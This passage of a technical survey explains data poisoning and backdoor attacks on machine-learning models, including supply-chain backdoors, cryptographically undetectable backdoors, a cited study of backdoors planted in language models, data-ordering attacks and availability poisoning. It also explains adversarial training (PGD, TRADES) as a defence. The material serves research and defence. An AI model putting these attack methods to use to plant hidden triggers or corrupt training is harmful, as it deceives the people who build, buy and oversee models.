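Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. The supplier can tamper with that model without having the original training data. In the TrojNN attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker works out a trigger from the trained network and then retrains the network on other data that contains the trigger. Other attackers change the network's structure, or design a backdoor to survive when the developer retrains the last few layers. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

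A buyer may be unable to remove a backdoor by training the model further. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. This extreme version is easy to suspect, though, because a buyer who checked would notice that training had no effect.

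An attacker can also leave every example and label intact and change only the order in which they reach the model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, suggest that malicious code in the operating system, the disk or the software that shuffles the data could do this. Models train on small batches, and each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left. After N steps of size η, the parameters are approximately

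θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁),

where Lⱼ is the loss on batch j, ∇ marks its gradient and ∇² its matrix of second derivatives. Only the last term depends on the order.

For example, suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Batch A has gradient θ − 1 and pulls the parameter towards 1, while batch B has gradient θ + 1 and pulls it towards −1. If A comes first, the parameter goes to 0.1 and then to −0.01. If B comes first, it goes to −0.1 and then to 0.01. A random order tends to even out such differences over thousands of steps, but an attacker who chooses the order can make them add up.

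In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker watches the first pass through the data, trains a small substitute model on it, and then sorts the examples by the substitute's loss. A ResNet-18 normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the attacker rearranged individual images, the model's best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, which it reached during the first pass, before the rearranging began. Afterwards it did little better than guessing. Reordering only whole batches lowered accuracy less, to 78–80%, and did no real harm to a news-article classifier.

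The attacker can even plant a backdoor with unaltered images, by choosing ones whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data, though the results varied widely between runs. Filtering the data can't stop this attack, because nothing is wrong with any of the examples. Adversarial training alters the examples it receives but doesn't control which ones arrive or when. A trainer could prevent this attack by generating the random order independently and checking that the system follows it.

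### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A customer who outsources all of a model's training has the least protection. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor in the model and keep a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The researchers show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor can be built so that no test can find it in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time.

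Their first construction works with any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The company adds a checker for digital signatures to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, someone reading the model's code might notice the checker.

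The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple network with random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ are normally drawn at random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer instead picks them so that the inner product of each one with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the classification. Telling these vectors from random ones would require solving certain lattice problems, such as finding approximately the shortest vectors in a high-dimensional grid. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems in the worst case. A similar construction for a network with one layer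 of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, assumes the average-case hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph.

Adversarial training can't rule out these backdoors, even if it works perfectly. A dishonest trainer could deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though anyone with the key can find an adversarial example for every input. The model's measured robust accuracy would be high, because the attacks used to measure it don't use the key.

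Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Most networks also train their early layers by gradient descent, and it is not known whether the hidden backdoors would survive that. The customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too. The customer could also add noise to each input and average the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor only if the change to the input that triggers it is small compared with the noise, and a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

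An attacker who can only poison data has less power to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can run the same procedure and recover it. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted recovery. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part. The argument also doesn't cover poisoned inputs optimised around a secret, or a trainer who tampers with the weights or the random numbers.

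## Why does adversarial training make a model harder to fool?

When nobody has tampered with the training data or procedure, adversarial training helps a model handle the altered examples it was trained on, as expected. For less obvious reasons, the model also resists new alterations of new inputs and loses accuracy on unaltered ones. Researchers' two main explanations are that the model stops relying on patterns that a small alteration can reverse, and that its loss rises more slowly as an input moves away from its original value.

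### The objective and the algorithm

Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters θ that minimise

E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over all possible examples and S is the set of alterations within the defence budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the maximum loss for an input is below log 2, or about 0.69, then p stays above one half for every alteration in S, so no attack within the budget can change the model's answer.

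Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within S. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, their training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Keep θ fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel value by 2, in whichever direction raises the loss.
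3. If a pixel value is now more than 8 from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken seven steps.
5. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the altered images, with their original labels, and take an ordinary training step to lower the loss.
6. Start again with the next batch.

In symbols, each step of the search is

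x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel value is 120 and the random start moves it to 117. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stops at the limit of 128.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an earlier search that needs less computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples gave no real protection at a budget of 8. Their larger CIFAR-10 network then classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, but 0.0% of PGD examples. The single step produces a narrow range of alterations, and the network had learned to handle only those. After training on PGD examples, the same architecture classified 50.0% of PGD examples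 correctly.

Seven steps might still miss the worst alteration. To check how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at peaks far apart, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their results are reasonable evidence about gradient-based attacks, but can't rule out an isolated, much higher peak that such attacks rarely find.

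The model also needs more capacity than an ordinary classifier, because its boundary has to keep a whole box of altered versions of each training image on the right side, rather than just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

### Does each training step reduce the worst-case loss?

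The trainer treats the alteration as fixed when updating θ. But a new θ can have a different worst alteration, so it isn't obvious that lowering the loss on the current one lowers the maximum. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which it does. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over S. If the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous, S is closed and bounded, and a single alteration δ* gives the maximum, then

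∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The trainer can therefore ignore how δ* depends on θ. A tiny change in θ may shift δ*, but because δ* maximises the loss, the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Many use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and whose slope changes suddenly at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on such a point. PGD also finds only approximate maxima, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that an alteration short of the maximum can give the trainer a useless direction. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update still lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found.

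Ties cause a subtler problem. When several alterations share the maximum, a step based on just one of them can raise φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this, correcting a claim by Mądry and colleagues that such a step always lowers φ. Suppose two alterations give the same loss, and the gradients with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) for the first and (−1, 1) for the second. A step of −0.1 times the first gradient lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of (0, −0.1) would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and wrongly concluded that moving the other way must lower it.

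Near-ties seem to be normal, since Cevher reports in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* that searches from different starting points on the same image end at clearly different alterations with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected update, which made a CIFAR-10 model robust faster early in training. But ordinary PGD still did better on networks with ReLU neurons and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling values inside a network), and they say current theory can't explain this.

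The loss can also be higher for an alteration that leaves the model's answer correct than for one that makes it wrong. Suppose an image belongs to class A, and one alteration gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second makes the model answer wrongly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that using cross-entropy in place of the classification error removes the guarantee that the min-max objective seemed to give. In their alternative, the attacker maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct one, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy. The resulting models were about as robust as those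 from standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training.

The case for PGD training is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, and the finished models resisted attacks that weren't used in training. Proofs cover much simpler cases. For example, Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* gives guarantees for two-layer networks when a linear boundary can separate the classes, and its proofs rely on changing the attacker's loss.

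### Why many tiny changes add up

With a linear classifier, we can work out exactly what the attacker gains and what training can do about it. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

An alteration δ changes the margin by the sum of y·wᵢ·δᵢ over all the inputs. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The most harmful choice is δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives

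worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|.

With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, for example, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this effect grows with the number of inputs. If n weights have an average size of m, the worst alteration lowers the margin by εmn, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the margin can fall by 3,072 times εm. If the weights are all the same size and each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically changes by only about √3,072, or 55, times εm. A classifier can therefore be nearly immune to random noise but easy to fool with an alteration chosen to lower the margin.

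For the same reason, training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with changes of up to 25% of the brightness scale. After ordinary training, the model misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. With random noise added to the training images, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%, but FGSM is a single-step attack, and the error rate would probably be higher under a stronger one.

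In logistic regression, the loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). Adversarial training replaces m with the worst margin, so the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − m)).

Adversarial training now penalises each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the margins than it lets the attacker take away. L1 regularisation, a common technique, also penalises Σᵢ|wᵢ|, but it adds the penalty to the loss. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, so its effect almost disappears once the model classifies an example with a large enough margin.

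Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear over small distances for the same explanation to apply. FGSM's success supports this argument, since FGSM is guaranteed to find the strongest attack only on a linear model. However, a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses more of these pieces than a random direction does. The linear case explains how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't accurately describe a real network, even for inputs very close to the original image.

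### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain which weights adversarial training removes. The version below, with normally distributed features, follows *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to study poisoned data.

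Suppose an input's class, y, is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature with mean y and variance 1, and 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02y and variance 1. A weak feature alone predicts the class correctly 50.8% of the time. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04.

The most accurate classifier on clean inputs weights each feature by its mean in class +1, so the strong feature has a weight of 1 and each weak feature 0.02.

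1. The average margin is 1 + 10,000 × 0.02² = 5. The variance is also 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. The margin is positive 98.7% of the time.
2. The weights add up to 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 = 201, so the attacker can lower every margin by 0.04 × 201 = 8.04.
3. The average margin is then −3.04, and accuracy falls to 8.7%.

Together, the weak features are very informative, but the attack changes each one's mean from 0.02y to −0.02y, so they all point to the wrong class.

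When a linear classifier is trained against an attack budget of 0.04, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.02 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.04. A negative weight would be even worse. The best weight is therefore zero, so the classifier uses only the strong feature. Its accuracy is 84.1% on clean inputs and 83.1% under attack, and the attack reduces its average margin only from 1 to 0.96.

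A smaller defence budget shrinks the weights on the weak features but does not reduce them to zero. With a budget of 0.01, the best weights are 0.99 for the strong feature and 0.01 for each weak one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best linear classifier for each defence budget.

| Defence budget | Clean inputs | Attack budget of 0.01 | Attack budget of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.7 | 90.9 | 8.7 |
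| 0.01 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 22.8 |
| 0.04 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 |

A trainer who expects only the smaller attack should choose the smaller defence budget, because the larger budget would make the model lose useful features for no benefit.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in a similar model no classifier can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Their strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. The weak features together are almost always right, but the attacker can make them look exactly as they would in the other class. This makes an ordinary input, whose strong feature is right, indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Those unaltered inputs are 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It can therefore be right about at most a fifth of the altered ordinary inputs,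 which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. More training data wouldn't change this, because the two kinds of input would still be indistinguishable.

It is unclear whether real images force the same choice between accuracy and robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but ordinary training doesn't. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the limit on alterations to training images near the decision boundary hardly affected robustness. If that holds, a trainer could perhaps use smaller alterations for those images and recover some of the lost accuracy.

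### Do real images contain non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real images have the same structure as this model. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst alteration to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training does not exclude such features, because it favours anything that helps prediction.

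Their most striking experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

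When they chose the new classes at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Gabriel Goh pointed out in a response that some of that accuracy could come from robust features that the alterations slightly strengthened. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. Any network that relied on the visible shapes would have made systematic mistakes on the clean test images, but the new network still scored 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have carried information about real cats. The relabelled poisons that Fowl and colleagues tested, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

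In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same numbers in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. The new images kept the features that this network used, while any other features no longer matched the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

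This account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both networks will have learned similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical data too.

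But non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't rely on these features "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should study them separately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with each other.

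Other critics question how useful non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features were much less useful than robust ones in this setting, so they may be shortcuts that work only in training with labels. Networks trained without labels on robust features alone were also largely non-robust under AutoAttack, which suggests that removing non-robust features from the data isn't a dependable substitute for adversarial training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust models classify better than ordinary models do. It attributes the difference to non-robust features, which can mislead ordinary models on particular images even if they are useful on average.

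### A smoother loss

The other explanation concerns the shape of the loss around each input and doesn't depend on what the features mean. Over a short distance, the loss is roughly a straight slope, so the linear derivation gives

max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε Σᵢ|∂L/∂xᵢ|.

For a small budget, adversarial training therefore reduces both the loss on the original input and the slope of the loss in every direction that an attacker could use.

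Mądry and colleagues' measurements fit this. The highest loss that PGD could find around a test image was much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. They also found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of a robust MNIST network did anything, and that each of those applied a threshold to individual pixels. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect, because the filter outputs zero in both cases. But when the researchers built similar thresholds into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image, so training must have made other changes that they didn't identify.

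The loss has to stay low throughout the permitted region. A gentle slope at the original input does not guarantee this, because the loss can rise steeply a little further away. This problem is a form of gradient masking and can occur after single-step training. The trainer therefore needs a search that explores more of the region.

In a linear classifier, the two explanations are the same, because ignoring the weak features also makes the classifier much less sensitive to small changes. If the weight vector in the example above is scaled to length 1, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 90 for the ordinary classifier and 1 for the robust one. In a deep network the explanations can differ, and both seem to be partly right. Smoothness explains Nakkiran's examples, which depend on the irregularities of one network, but only the explanation based on features shows how a network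 can learn to recognise real cats by training on altered images of dogs.

### TRADES

If smoothness matters, the trainer can train for it directly. TRADES, which *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) treated as a state-of-the-art method, splits the errors under attack into two groups. The first contains inputs the model misclassifies even when they are unaltered, and the second contains inputs it misclassifies only after the attacker alters them. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% of images under their twenty-step attack. If the attack corrected none of the original errors, the second group made up 41.5% of all images.

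TRADES has a separate term for each group. It minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{δ ∈ S} D(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) log(pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)), which is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they diverge. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second rewards answers that don't change under attack.

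Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the worst altered version. The first term is 0.11 and D is 0.23. The trainer sets β, which controls how much the second term counts. With β = 0, this is ordinary training. With a very large β, the model could do well by giving the same answer for every image, which would make its answers stable but useless. Standard adversarial training has no β, so the trainer can adjust the balance only by changing the budget or mixing in clean examples.

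### The cost in computation and data

An ordinary training step calculates one gradient for each batch. PGD training with seven steps calculates seven more to find the alterations, so it takes roughly eight times as long. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, which takes about 41 times as long. Training on fewer examples can save time, and Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, propose a way to choose a small subset that still represents the full data.

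Adversarial training also tends to need more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that with very few training images, especially on MNIST, it improved accuracy even on unaltered images, because the altered images served as extra examples. With more training images, it became less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training. They also cite work by Schmidt and colleagues suggesting that a robust classifier can take more examples to learn than an accurate one.

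The model with 10,000 weak features shows why. The trainer has to estimate the true means from n examples, with a typical error of 1/√n for each feature. A simple learner fixes the length of the weight vector and maximises the average worst-case margin on its training data. It drops a feature only if the feature's estimated mean is between −0.04 and 0.04. With 100 examples, the typical error is 0.1, so most of the weak features seem strong enough to keep. The table gives this learner's approximate accuracy in per cent.

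| Training examples | Ordinary training, clean inputs | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 83 |

A thousand examples are enough to train a fairly accurate ordinary classifier, but the adversarially trained one still relies on thousands of features that seem robust only by chance. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, by Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, gives an exact theory for linear classifiers in this situation, where the number of examples is not much larger than the number of features.

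Labelled photographs are expensive, so researchers also add unlabelled photographs or synthetic images from a generative model. An ordinary classifier can supply the missing labels, and its mistakes do limited harm if they are rare. TRADES can also use images without labels in its second term, which only compares the model's predictions with each other. The extra images have to resemble those the model will be used on, or its predictions become stable around the wrong kind of image. Extra data also can't remove a limit that comes from the inputs. In the example with 10,000 weak features, no linear classifier can score above 83.1% under attack, however many examples it is trained on.

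## Does adversarial training restore accuracy lost to altered training data?

Adversarial training usually restores most of the clean accuracy that an availability attack takes away, if the defence budget is about as large as the attack budget. These attacks slightly change every training image but leave the labels correct, so an ordinary model learns the added pattern instead of the object. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) supported this defence with a short proof and tests against six attacks. Later attacks exploited the defence's limits. One leaves clean accuracy intact, or even raises it, but makes the model much less robust to altered inputs.

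### Why the trainer's search covers the clean data

Suppose the attacker moves a clean training input xᵢ to xᵢ + pᵢ, where no entry of pᵢ is larger than ε. The trainer sees only the altered input, but searches through every alteration δ of up to ε around it. One of those alterations is −pᵢ, which gives back the clean input. The worst alteration has at least as high a loss as this one, so

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + pᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≥ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

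The average adversarial loss on the poisoned training set is therefore at least as high as the average ordinary loss on the clean data. A trainer who reduces the adversarial loss to 0.3 knows that the model's loss on the clean images is at most 0.3, even without seeing those images.

Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions of data. They measure the gap between the clean distribution D and the poisoned distribution D̂ with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. There are many ways to move probability around so that D becomes D̂, and the distance is the length of the longest single move in the plan that keeps that move as short as possible. Because only the longest move counts, moving one image in a thousand by 8 can give the same distance as moving all of them by 8. Changing a label counts as an infinitely long move, which restricts the attacker to clean-label poisoning.

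Their Theorem 1 states that if the distance between D and D̂ is at most ε, then for every classifier f

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂).

R_nat is the average loss on unaltered inputs, and R_adv is the average loss on the worst alteration of each input within ε. The proof has three steps:

1. The distance is the same in both directions, so D lies within ε of D̂.
2. The loss on D is therefore no higher than the highest loss on any distribution within ε of D̂.
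3. That highest loss equals the adversarial loss on D̂, because choosing the worst nearby distribution amounts to choosing the worst alteration of each input.

The proof holds however the attacker chose the poison, so it also covers an adaptive attacker who knows the defence in full. But it assumes that the trainer draws examples at random from the poisoned distribution. Tao and colleagues note that an attacker might exploit the order of the examples if the trainer treats them as a sequence, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

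The argument fails if the defence budget is smaller than the attack budget. If the attacker changed a pixel by 8 and the trainer searches only up to 4, the search can move the pixel at most halfway back to its clean value. The adversarial loss can then be low while the clean loss is high. If the defence budget is too large, the inequality still holds, but its two sides may be far apart.

Even with the right budget, the guarantee is weak for real networks. The theorem also applies to error rates, so the error on clean data is at most the error under attack on poisoned data. In a later paper, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao and colleagues trained a network adversarially on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 47% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. If a network did equally well on poisoned data, the theorem would guarantee a clean accuracy of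 only about 47%. In practice, clean accuracy after such training is above 80%, so the theorem accounts for only part of the method's success.

### What happens to the weak features

In the model from the previous section, which has one strong feature of mean y and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.02y, the best ordinary classifier is right 98.7% of the time on clean data. Tao and colleagues consider a poisoner who shifts each weak feature by twice its mean. In this model, the shift requires an attack budget of 0.04 and moves the weak features' means in the training data from 0.02y to −0.02y.

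1. Ordinary training on this data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of −0.02.
2. On clean data, the strong feature adds 1 to the average margin, but the weak features subtract 10,000 × 0.02² = 4.
3. The average margin is −3 and its standard deviation is 2.24, so clean accuracy is only 9.0%.

Adversarial training on the same data, with a defence budget of 0.04, gives the weak features no weight. A unit of negative weight on a weak feature would gain 0.02 on the poisoned data but let the adversary take away 0.04. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and classifies 84.1% of clean inputs correctly, the same accuracy that adversarial training on clean data achieves. The defence therefore removes the harm from the poison, but it doesn't recover the 14.6 percentage points of accuracy that the weak features added.

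A smaller defence budget of 0.02 would also have worked in this example, because it is enough to cancel the poisoned means, which are 0.02 from zero. A budget of 0.01 leaves clean accuracy at 23.6%. If the poisoner's budget were 0.08, the poisoner could move the weak means to −0.06. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.04 would then still give the weak features negative weights, and clean accuracy would be 8.5%.

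A poisoner can also shift the means of the weak features the other way, from 0.02y to 0.06y. An ordinary classifier then relies on these features too much, but its clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 98.7% to 98.4% with 10,000 weak features and from 85.4% to 82.7% in the worst case, with about 280. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.04 takes 0.04 off each mean and brings the weak features back to about their proper weight. The attack is more effective at lowering robust accuracy than clean accuracy.

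### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on a ResNet-18 with both budgets set at 8/255. They used Feng and colleagues' noise generator and five attacks of their own, which either changed each image differently or applied the same pattern to every image in a class. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
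|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Feng and colleagues' generator | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Adversarial examples aimed at one wrong class per class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Changes that make each image easier to classify correctly | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

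The attacks cut the accuracy of ordinary training from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. With adversarial training, accuracy was between 82.84% and 86.74% on the altered data, compared with 85.18% on clean data. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little. Random noise of the same size hardly helped, probably because it rarely cancels a pattern that an attacker has spread over thousands of pixels.

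The same poisoned images lowered the accuracy of most of the other architectures that Tao and colleagues tried, and adversarial training again recovered much of the loss. It also helped in self-supervised learning, where the network had to predict how far each image had been rotated.

If nobody has poisoned the data, adversarial training lowers accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%. A trainer with some trusted test images can easily notice these attacks, and so can train a model in the ordinary way first and switch to adversarial training only if accuracy on those images collapses. Tao and colleagues also recommend adding clean examples to the training data where possible, which improved the results of both ordinary and adversarial training.

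None of the six attackers tried to get past adversarial training. The table therefore describes how it performs against attackers who don't expect it.

### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes an early attempt to design an attack that works against adversarial training. The attack takes its noise from adversarially trained models, on the reasoning that features such models rely on should survive adversarial training. It succeeded only when it also pushed all the images of a class towards the same wrong class. According to Tao and colleagues, however, the attack budget was 32/255, while the defence budgets were smaller, such as 8/255 and 16/255. Theorem 1 does not guarantee protection when the attack budget is larger than the defence budget.

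*Robust Unlearnable Examples* set out to repair the noise of Huang and colleagues, which protects images from scraping by making the training loss as small as possible. Adversarial training defeats that noise because the trainer's search pushes the loss back up. The repaired noise has to keep the loss low even after the search:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρᵤ} max_{‖aᵢ‖ ≤ ρₐ} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ).

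Here δᵢ is the protective noise on image i, with limit ρᵤ, and aᵢ is the alteration the protector expects the trainer to make, with limit ρₐ. To solve this, a program uses PGD to find the worst aᵢ, holds it fixed, and adjusts δᵢ to lower the loss. After several rounds, it updates the network and moves to the next batch.

The program also averages over the random crops and flips that trainers apply to images. A network trained adversarially with a budget of 4/255 reached 48.16% accuracy on clean test images when the program included this step and 89.41% when it didn't, which is almost the same as with unprotected data.

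The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when all the training images carry noise of up to 8/255. The robust unlearnable examples use ρₐ = 4/255.

| Defence budget | Unprotected data | Huang and colleagues' noise | Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples | Robust unlearnable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 |
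| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

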